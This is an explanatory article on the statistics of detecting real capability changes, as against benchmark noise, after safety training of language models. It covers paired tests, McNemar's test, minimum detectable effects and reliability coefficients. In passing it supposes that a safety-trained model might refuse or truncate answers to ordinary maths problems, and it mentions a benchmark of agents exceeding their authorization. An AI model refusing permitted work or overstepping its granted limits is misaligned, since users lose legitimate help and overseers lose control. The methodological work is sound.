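# Telling Real Capability Change from Benchmark Noise after Safety Interventions

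## What a reported side effect claims, and why scores move on their own

Developers often modify large language models to make them safer, for example by training them to refuse requests for help with a crime. These safety interventions can also have side effects, which are unintended changes in the model's other abilities. For example, the model may become worse or better at mathematics. Developers look for side effects by giving the model the same tests before and after the intervention, but test scores also change when the model stays the same.

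In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 examples of safe responses to harmful questions. The share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 30.8%. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, also fell, from 40% (12 problems) to 30% (9 problems). The paper gives no error bars, and all its AIME scores are whole multiples of one thirtieth, which is consistent with a single attempt at each problem.

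At least four things could explain the three lost problems:

1. The training made the model worse at mathematics.
2. The model is as good as before, but its answers came out differently this time. Models like this one choose each word partly at random, so a second run rarely reproduces the first.
3. The 30 problems happened to suit the original model. On another 30 of the same difficulty the gap might vanish or reverse.
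4. The model can still solve the problems but now answers in a way that loses marks. It may refuse, cut its reasoning short, or write the answer in a form that the marking program does not recognise.

Re-running the test deals with lucky answers, and adding problems deals with a lucky set of problems. Neither helps if the model has picked up a habit of refusing, because the habit will be there on every run. In a second dataset that Huang and colleagues used, every example contains the same one-line reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" A model trained on it could plausibly repeat that line when given a geometry problem.

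### Safety interventions and what developers claim about them

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main methods. Developers can filter harmful material out of a model's training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has people rate the model's answers, then trains it towards the answers they prefer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and adversarial training exposes it to attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from the model. Steering and related methods act on the model's internal representation of a concept, such as violence. Side effects are plausible for all of these methods because harmful and useful abilities overlap. For example, the coding skill that helps a programmer also helps someone who wants to break into a network.

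Reports on side effects make one of three claims about an ability the intervention did not target: it fell (a side cost), it rose (a side benefit), or it showed no loss. Reports of no loss usually use words such as "preserved" or "maintained". Huang and colleagues call a side cost of safety training a "safety tax".

Papers using the same training data have reported degraded, preserved and possibly improved capability. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset of the same name, concluded that training on it preserves performance on every benchmark tested and may improve some scores. Yet one of the paper's models dropped from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, from 12 correct answers to 10. Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples from the dataset and reported degradation, with a loss of three problems on AIME. The two teams used different models and also drew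 on other benchmarks, but the AIME losses behind their opposite conclusions differ by only one problem.

A claim of a side effect, whether harmful or beneficial, needs evidence of a difference larger than chance would produce. A claim of no loss needs evidence that the true loss is smaller than an equivalence margin, the largest loss that would still count as negligible. The tester has to set this margin beforehand. Without it, a worse test makes the claim of no loss easier to make, because a small and noisy test seldom detects a difference.

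### What a score estimates

A benchmark is a set of items (questions or tasks) with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. AIME 2024 has 30 items, so the smallest possible change in a single-run score is one item, or 3.3 points.

In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and traits through tests, an observed score is one of many that the same person could have got. It is the sum of a true score and an error, where the true score is the average over endless repetitions of the test. The observed score of s1.1-32B before safety training was 40%, but its true score might be 34% or 47%.

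*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that safety training harms "reasoning" is about the wider population. To draw conclusions about that population, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the benchmark questions as a random draw from a large unseen pool. This is an idealisation, since competition committees don't pick problems at random, but without it the conclusions apply only to 30 particular problems.

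### Three kinds of noise

**Prediction noise** arises because the same model answers the same item differently on different runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points, most on the smallest benchmarks. In a separate set of ten runs, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 6.3 points. The difference between two single runs of that unchanged model therefore has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a ten-point drop would not be unusual. Moving a model to different computers shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points.

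Developers can make a model always choose its most probable next word by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Jiang and colleagues tested this way, but some noise remains even at that setting. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that computers round their sums, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), and that the order of the sums can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change the final answer.

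Averaging over many answers per problem makes benchmark scores less noisy. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), each AIME score is an average over 32 answers per problem, and scores from repeated evaluations of the same model have a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points.

**Data noise** arises because a benchmark contains only a finite sample of the questions it could have contained. Re-running the model on the same questions does not reduce it. Wang (2025) gives the simplest case in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both would give exactly the same answers if asked again. Suppose each model knows the answer to half of all the questions in the pool. The number right in a sample of 100 then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 50 and 52 are both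 ordinary results. If the two models' successes are unrelated, their scores will differ by two or more questions about five times in six.

AIME itself shows how much the choice of items matters. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes three repeated evaluations of two unmodified models on three years' papers, with eight answers per problem. Their averages come to:

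| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.7% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 70.1% | 65.6% | 71.1% |

The gap between the models is 25 points on the 2024 exam and 36 points on the 2026 exam. Some of that difference may come from memorization rather than luck. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of work on small reasoning models, notes that AIME 2024 problems turn up in training data and that some models can complete half of them from memory. Either way, the gap on one year's problems would mislead readers about the gap on another's.

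The variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the variances from prediction noise and data noise. Lowering the temperature can move variance from the first to the second without reducing the total. In an example from Miller, a model's chances of success on true-or-false items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance per item is 1/4, the sum of a prediction variance of 1/6 and a data variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, an item with a 60% chance of success becomes a certain success, and one with a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. The prediction variance disappears, the data variance triples to 1/4, and the total stays at 1/4.

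**Training noise** is variation between models that received the same intervention with different random seeds. Its size seems to vary considerably from case to case. *Consensus as Privileged Context* reports 0.3 points over three training runs of one method. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance predicts, and on another, fewer did. Huang and colleagues report one result per training dataset, so even if that copy of s1.1-32B did lose mathematical ability, a second copy trained with another seed might have lost less or more.

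### From noise to a verdict

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. When a model answers each of n items once and gets a share p right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This includes both prediction noise and data noise, but not training noise. On a 30-problem benchmark, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points for a model that gets 40% right and 8.4 for one that gets 30% right.

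A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The score before safety training has an interval from about 22% to 58%, and the score afterwards one from about 14% to 46%. For the difference, the two standard errors combine as √(8.9² + 8.4²) = 12.2 points, so the interval runs from a loss of 34 points to a gain of 14. (With only 30 items the formula is rough, but greater precision would not rescue the comparison.)

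A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing changed and calculates how often chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Here that probability is about 41%, and by convention researchers call a result significant when the probability is below 5%.

That calculation wastes information because it treats the two scores as unrelated, even though both models were tested on the same 30 problems. Kübler and colleagues liken the situation to a medical trial that tests the same patients before and after treatment. A paired comparison goes item by item and counts only the flips, the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If capability did not change, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

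Huang and colleagues' table does not show which problems flipped, but there are few enough possibilities to check. The strongest evidence for a real loss would be that the safety-trained model lost three problems and gained none, but three flips would all be losses by chance one time in eight. If it lost eight and gained five, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided, in that direction, 29% of the time. No combination of flips that gives a net loss of three is significant at the 5% level. With 30 problems and one attempt at each, a drop can be significant on this test only if the model has a net loss of at least five problems, or almost 17 points.

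None of this shows that the model's ability stayed the same. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with the chosen power. If safety training truly lowered s1.1-32B from 40% to 30%, a comparison of overall scores on 30 problems would reach significance only about one time in eight. The AIME result is therefore compatible with either no loss or a severe one, so the evidence for Huang and colleagues' claim has to come mostly from the two larger benchmarks on which the model's score also fell.

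### How far the comparison with human testing holds

Psychometrics is relevant here because its practitioners have long used short lists of items to estimate abilities that nobody can observe directly. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies the field's concepts to AI one by one. Run-to-run randomness corresponds to the error that appears when a person takes the same test twice, and a coding benchmark of 200 items is one sample from the space of all coding problems.

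The analogy first fails on memory. People remember their earlier answers, learn from them and get tired, so nobody can observe a long series of independent attempts by one person. Test theorists had to define the true score through a thought experiment in which someone erases the examinee's memory between questions. With a language model, the tester can just start a new session, and the model retains nothing from the last one. A laboratory can therefore measure a model's true score on a fixed set of items as closely as it is willing to pay for, so the prediction noise in a published comparison depends partly on how much the laboratory chose to spend.

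Models are also more sensitive than people to how a question is phrased. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports the concern that even minor changes to a prompt can produce inconsistent results, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that answers reflect a stable ability. A score can therefore change solely because the prompt used after the intervention differs from the one used before it.

Two versions of one model resemble each other far more than two people do. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same items, and the overlap should be greater still when one model is a lightly retrained copy of the other. This similarity makes paired comparisons more precise. Kübler and colleagues, who study models compressed to run faster, describe a typical pair as scoring around 50% each and disagreeing on about 10% of items. Treating those two scores as independent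 would overstate the standard error of their difference by a factor of about 2.2. Safety training may well cause more disagreements than compression does, so the 10% figure should not be applied to a safety-trained model without counting its disagreements. Psychometric tools designed to distinguish people of widely different ability are less suited to two versions of one model, which may barely differ.

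## Theory: how many items it takes to see a change

A test can reveal a side effect only if the effect is large compared with the standard error of the difference between the scores before and after the intervention. That error depends on the number of items and on how often the two versions of the model score differently on the same item, which can't be calculated from their overall scores alone.

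### Standard errors of one score and of a difference

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of p and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a randomly chosen item, its score is 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below the average with probability 1 − p. The variance of one item's score is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). The benchmark score is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the benchmark score is the square root of that, √(p(1 − p)/n).

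When two models take different tests, or when a paper prints only their overall scores, the variances of the two scores add:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two models of similar accuracy this is √2, or about 1.4, times the standard error of either score.

When both models answer the same items, the tester can subtract the scores item by item and treat the differences as the data. The variance of an item's difference is

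Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the standard error is the square root of that variance divided by n. The covariance term is large when the two models succeed and fail on the same items. If a benchmark happens to contain too many hard items, both scores drop and the gap between them hardly moves. The unpaired formula counts that bad luck twice, once for each model, while the paired formula cancels it. Miller points out that the random part of one model's answer has nothing to do with the random part of the other's, so the whole saving comes from agreement about which items are hard.

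If both models have accuracy p and their item scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between their scores on an item is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Pairing then reduces the number of items needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) tests this on 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paired design needed fewer items every time, by a median factor of 2.15. Among the ten best models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with 12,032 items, correlations between models adjacent in the ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. The correlation between a safety-trained model and its original could fall anywhere in that range, depending on how much the training changed the model.

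Many calculators give the number of items per model for an unpaired test, and multiplying that number by 1 − ρ is a risky way to adjust it. Kotawala shows that for three common tools the result is about half the correct number. To separate accuracies of 65% and 60% at a correlation of ρ = 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items when the test needs 1,028.

### Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect

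At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold half the time, so the power would be 50%. To reach 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes the minimum detectable effect about 2.8 standard errors. Smaller effects can still be significant, but the test will miss them more than one time in five.

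Miller writes the minimum detectable effect δ as

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

- z_α/2 is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
- n is the number of independent items.
- ω² is the variance, from item to item, of the gap between the two models' chances of success. It is the data noise that survives pairing.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances, averaged over items.
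- K_A and K_B are the numbers of times each model answers each item.

Miller's example has 198 items, the same number as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both prediction variances are 1/6 and ω² is 1/9. With one answer per item from each model, the standard error is 4.7 points and the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per item, the minimum detectable effect falls to 7.5 points.

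The value of 1/9 appears to be a mistake. Miller assumes the same evenly spread chances of success as in the temperature example, with a variance of 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances. These assumptions give ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which changes the minimum detectable effects to 12.9 and 6.8 points. The formula is sound, and the example's conclusion hardly changes.

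### Why more runs cannot remove data noise

In Miller's formula, K divides the prediction variances but not ω², so even with endless runs, the test in the example could not detect a difference smaller than 6.6 points with 80% power (5.7 with the corrected ω²). Endless runs would give each model's exact chance of success on each of the 198 items, but no information about items outside the benchmark. Suppose an intervention weakens a model in chemistry and strengthens it in physics. The measured side effect then depends on the mix of chemistry and physics items, which repeated runs don't change.

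Repeating each item therefore brings diminishing returns. For a single model whose chances of success on the items are evenly spread between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that two answers per item cut the variance of the score by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, with a limit of two thirds. On multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, the tester can reach that limit at once by reading off the probability the model gives to the right option.

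How much repetition helps depends on the balance between ω² and the prediction noise. Wang measured both by splitting the variance of the paired difference in the same way as the variance of a single score. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part, even between unrelated models. For checkpoints from two training runs with the same starting point, tested on 500 software repair tasks, the data part was about a sixth of the prediction part. Averaging 36 answers per task would then reduce the detectable difference to about a quarter of its former size. A before-and-after comparison of one model resembles this second case, so repeated runs are probably worthwhile for anyone studying side effects. The balance also depends on settings such as temperature. On a code-reading test, Wang found that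 prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2.

To measure the balance between prediction noise and data noise, a tester needs at least two answers per item, and preferably more. The spread of answers within each item gives the prediction noise. The spread of item averages gives the data noise, but only after a correction, because an average of five answers still contains a fifth of the prediction noise. Wang found that leaving out this correction on MATH500 produced errors of about 70% in the paired data variance, however many items the test had.

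Repeated runs also don't remove error caused by the wording of the items. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, gave seven small open models reworded versions of the items in eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 points. The direction varied even within a task. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised the scores of two others. Pairing cancels this error only if the model reacts to the wording in the same way before and after the intervention, and training a model to watch for suspicious phrasing might change how it reacts.

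Averaging also determines which ability the test measures. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of success on every item and another has 90%. Their average scores are 30 points apart, yet both would score 100% if they answered many times and submitted their most frequent answer. An intervention that makes a model less consistent can therefore look like a large loss on average accuracy but no loss under majority voting.

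### The standard error from flips

With one right-or-wrong answer per item, the paired calculation needs only two counts. Let b be the number of items that the original model got right and the modified one got wrong (losses), and c the number that went the other way (gains). The change in the score is (c − b)/n. An item's difference is 1, −1 or 0, so its square is 1 if the item flipped and 0 if it did not. The average square is the flip rate f = (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance:

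Var(A − B) = f − ((b − c)/n)²

For a change of a few points the second term is tiny. Dropping it gives the approximation that Kübler and colleagues use:

SE(paired) ≈ √(f/n)

The minimum detectable effect is then about 2.8 × √(f/n). On 500 items, it is 4.0 points if 10% of the items flip and 2.2 points if 3% flip. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering systems, a 3.0-point gain from one kind of change was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of items, because the first kind flipped only 2.5% to 7.5% of items.

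Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed to detect a true change of δ with 80% power, which is about 7.85 × f/δ²:

| True change | 25% of items flip | 10% flip | 4% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 79 | impossible |
| 5 points | 790 | 310 | impossible |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 870 | 350 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 7,800 | 3,100 |

Halving the change you want to detect quadruples the number of items you need. Some cells are impossible because a score cannot move by more points than the percentage of items that flip. These counts assume one answer per item, and averaging over several runs would lower them where prediction noise is large.

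### McNemar's exact test

*Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave the classic test based on flips alone. If the two models have the same true accuracy, the number of losses among the b + c flips has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

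Take an invented model that answers the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond before and after safety training:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 102 | 16 |
| **Wrong before** | 6 | 74 |

The score falls from 118 right answers (59.6%) to 108 (54.5%), a drop of 5.1 points. There are 22 flips, 16 of them losses. The probability of six or fewer heads in 22 tosses is

(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315 + 26,334 + 74,613) / 2²² = 110,056 / 4,194,304 = 0.026

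where each number in the sum counts the ways to get zero heads, one head, two heads and so on. A tester who would have reported a gain as readily as a loss should double this to 0.052, just short of significance. Kübler and colleagues, who look only for damage in compressed models, use the one-sided value, and by that standard the loss is significant. The choice has to come before the results, because a tester who picks a side afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

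An unpaired test of the same two scores has a standard error of 5.0 points and gives a p-value of 0.31. The paired standard error is √22/198, or 2.4 points. The drop therefore looks like ordinary noise when only the average scores are compared, but like a borderline finding when we count the items that flipped between right and wrong.

The exact test is also a little too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios where nothing had changed. With 10 to 30 pairs, the rate averaged only 0.9%, far below the 5% allowed. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any of the scenarios. One of the paper's examples, a trial with 161 cancer patients, has the same 16 and 6 flips as the invented table.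 The exact test gives a p-value of 0.052, the mid-p test 0.035 and McNemar's original approximation 0.033. These p-values also apply to the invented model, because the tests use only the flips.

The choice of test version rarely matters unless a result is close to the significance threshold. In simulations with 500 items, Kotawala found a median power of 76% for the exact test and 79% for mid-p. A result that is significant under one version but not another is weak evidence under both.

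No version of the test can detect much with few flips. The exact two-sided test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance, and the one-sided test needs five. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, gives the power for larger numbers. With nine flips, the true split has to be about 91 to 9 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a 75 to 25 split that often takes about 30 flips.

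Flips that are only noise make a real change harder to detect. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorization, has 45 paired scenarios. Its minimum detectable effect is about 18.5 points when 10 scenarios flip and 42.4 points when all 45 do.

### Wang's rule of thumb

Most papers do not report flip counts. For these cases, Wang offers a rule of thumb that the paired variance per item is about p(1 − p), so the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. The rule implies a flip rate of p(1 − p), which is 25% at 50% accuracy and 7% at 92%. It assumes a correlation ρ of 0.5.

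Wang derived the rule from item-level results for more than 100,000 pairs of models, on tests that mark answers right or wrong, including MATH500, the software repair tasks and the code-reading test. The supporting plots leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart. The pattern held across most tests, but when models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the noise is closer to that of two unrelated models.

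A simple theory explains the pattern. Suppose both models have the same chance u of solving a given item, and u varies across items according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so models nearly always solve some items and nearly always fail others. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/2. If the two models answer independently, they disagree on an item with probability 2u(1 − u), which averages exactly p(1 − p) over the distribution.

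The theory treats the two answers to an item as separate draws. This suits two different models, but not a lightly edited model that always chooses its most probable next word, because such a model repeats most of its original's answers, right or wrong. For the typical compressed model that Kübler and colleagues describe, the rule predicts that 25% of items flip instead of 10%, so it overstates the standard error by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. For the two MMLU-Pro models with a correlation of 0.99, it overstates the standard error by a factor of about seven.

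At ordinary temperatures, a light edit does less to reduce the number of items needed. Even an unmodified model gets many items right in one run and wrong in another, and under the Beta theory it disagrees with itself as often as with another model of equal ability. The similarity between the two versions helps only when the tester averages over many answers. The rule is a reasonable default for single answers at ordinary temperature, and closer to an upper bound for deterministic answers from a lightly edited model.

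### What four common benchmarks can detect

The table below applies the rule to four benchmarks. It assumes one answer per item, independent items, a two-sided test at the 5% level and normally distributed errors. The accuracies are also assumed, although 40% on AIME matches s1.1-32B before its safety training. The "light edit" column assumes 40% as many items flip as the rule predicts, which is the ratio in the example from Kübler and colleagues. All effects are in percentage points.

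| Benchmark | Items | Accuracy | Significance threshold | Minimum detectable effect | Same, unpaired | Same, light edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 40% | 17.5 | 25 | 35 | none |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 59% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 92% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 80% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

For the first row, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30) = 8.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the threshold, and multiplying by 2.8 gives the minimum detectable effect.

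A true loss of seven points on GPQA Diamond would reach significance only about half the time. On AIME, a true loss of ten points can reach significance only if the observed loss happens to be at least 17.5 points. The AIME row is also optimistic, because the exact two-sided test has 80% power to detect a true loss of 25 points only if the modified model solves no problem that the original missed. A light edit would change the result on about three AIME problems, too few to reach significance.

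MATH500 can detect smaller changes than its size suggests because a score of 92% varies less by chance than a score near 50%. At 50% accuracy, the same benchmark would have a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points. But a score of 92% can rise by only eight points, which leaves little room for a side benefit.

Even large benchmarks can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed published MMLU scores for nine models and tested all 36 pairs. Gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The analysis was unpaired because the item-level answers were not public, and a paired one might well have confirmed some of those gaps. Multiple testing is also a problem for safety papers that compare two models on ten benchmarks. If nothing changed and the benchmarks were independent,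 at least one would still show a "significant" difference about 40% of the time.

A change below these thresholds is not evidence of no loss, which takes an equivalence test.

### Items that come in clusters

These figures assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks draw items in groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in several languages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about different passages.

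Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the variance. For every pair of different items in the same cluster, the tester multiplies the two deviations from the average score, then adds up the products and divides by n². If items in a cluster tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models:

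| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Miller lists DROP as having 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error is three times what the ordinary formula gives, so the benchmark is only about as precise as 1,030 independent questions.

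Those ratios apply to single scores. In a paired comparison, shared difficulty within a cluster largely cancels, so clustering matters mainly when the gap between the models varies from cluster to cluster. Kotawala tested this on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters. The correction for clustering was modest for most neighbouring pairs, but one pair had a gap of 6.6 points that came mostly from particular subjects. Detecting a gap of that size would take 432 items if the clusters were ignored, but 13,621 with the correction, which is more than the benchmark contains.

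An intervention that aims to suppress dangerous biology or hacking skills could easily produce a gap of this kind, with a large loss in a few subjects and none elsewhere. Whether the correction is appropriate depends on the claim. Claiming that the model got worse on these 14 subjects requires enough items in each, while claiming that it got worse at general knowledge means generalizing from a small sample of 14 subjects. Kotawala therefore presents the calculation as a sensitivity check.

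### Very small tests

The multipliers 1.96 and 2.8 come from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using it for averages, but the approximation is good only when the sample is large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 items for models with known true accuracy. With 100 items, 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed items, did not fix this.

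The normal approximation fails most clearly when a score is near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 30 AIME problems, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single scores, runs from 89% to 100%. For comparisons they prefer Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every accuracy as equally plausible and then update on the results. They argue that this flat starting assumption lets the data dominate, in response to critics who call the starting assumptions of Bayesian methods arbitrary. In their simulations, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as the normal ones, even when the starting assumption was wrong.

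Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of items but don't name a cutoff. Wang considers it adequate above about 100 items, where Bowyer and colleagues' simulations still show a modest shortfall. For a paired comparison, the number of flips is a better guide than the number of items. A 500-item benchmark on which only 12 items flip is a very small test. The software library that Chandrahas describes switches to the exact version of McNemar's test for fewer than 25 flips.

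## Theory: reliability coefficients and what they say about a difference

Psychometricians often summarise a test's precision as a reliability coefficient, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a minimum detectable effect in points. AI researchers now report these coefficients for benchmarks and for the language models that mark answers. A coefficient depends on how much the tested models differ from one another as well as on how noisy the test is, so a benchmark with a coefficient of 0.95 can still miss a side effect that lowers scores by seven points.

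### Reliability as a ratio of variances

Classical test theory writes an observed score as X = T + E, the sum of a true score and an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances across a population of test-takers add:

σ_X² = σ_T² + σ_E²

The reliability coefficient is the share that comes from the true scores:

ρ = σ_T² / σ_X²

If the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 90 and the errors have a variance of 10, the reliability is 0.90. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, list two equivalent definitions of reliability: the correlation between scores on two parallel forms of the test, and the squared correlation between observed and true scores. The first is more practical because true scores can't be observed.

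### Estimating the coefficient

For a split-half estimate, the tester divides the items into two halves, scores every model on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. The result is the reliability of a test half as long, so it needs a correction. Making a test K times longer multiplies the true-score variance of the total by K². It multiplies the error variance only by K, because independent errors partly cancel. Putting both into the ratio gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

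ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With K = 2, a correlation of 0.80 between the halves becomes 1.6/1.8, or 0.89, for the whole test.

The same formula shows how reliability grows as a benchmark gets longer. Stanford AIMS Lab takes a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 and extends it to 100 and 200 items. The 30-item and 500-item values below lie on the same curve.

| Items | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
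|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The reliability coefficient levels off long before the benchmark stops getting better at detecting small differences. Going from 200 to 500 items adds less than 0.04 to the coefficient but cuts the minimum detectable effect by 37%.

Cronbach's alpha averages over all possible splits. For M items it is

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − Σσ_j² / σ_X²)

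where σ_j² is the variance of the models' scores on item j and σ_X² is the variance of their total scores. If the items had nothing in common, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. When models that do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the totals spread out and alpha rises. With 100 items, an average item variance of 0.2 and totals with a standard deviation of 12 items, alpha is 1.01 × (1 − 20/144) = 0.87. The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, is alpha for items marked right or wrong.

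The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a table with one row per test-taker and one column per run, judge or prompt. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses two versions of it to compare human and LLM judges. The consistency version is

ICC(C,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E)

where k is the number of columns, MS_R measures the variation between rows and MS_E the variation left over once row and column averages are removed. A judge who gives every answer an extra point does not affect it. The absolute-agreement version, ICC(A,1), adds a term for differences between columns to the denominator, so the generous judge lowers it. Consistency is enough if the same judge marks the model before and after safety training, because the extra point cancels. If the tester switches judges in between, the extra point looks like a side benefit.

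Each coefficient counts as error only what varied between the scores that went into it:

| Coefficient | What varies | Noise counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest correlation, or ICC over runs | The run | Prediction noise |
| Parallel forms with reworded prompts | The wording | Wording effects and prediction noise |
| Split-half, KR-20, alpha | The items | Data noise and prediction noise |
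| ICC over judges | The judge | Disagreement between judges |

Alpha includes prediction noise because, with one answer per item, nobody can separate a model's particular weakness on an item from an unlucky answer. None of these coefficients covers training noise unless the tester trains several copies of the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that retesting an LLM can also pick up unannounced updates by the provider.

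### From a coefficient to a threshold for change

Rearranging the definition of reliability gives the error variance, σ_E² = σ_X²(1 − ρ). Its square root is the standard error of measurement:

SEM = σ_X √(1 − ρ)

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 5 × √0.10, or 1.58 points.

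Clinical psychologists use the SEM to decide whether a patient has changed during therapy. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing the patient's change by the standard error of a difference between two scores. Both scores contain error, so the variances add:

S_diff = √(2 × SEM²)

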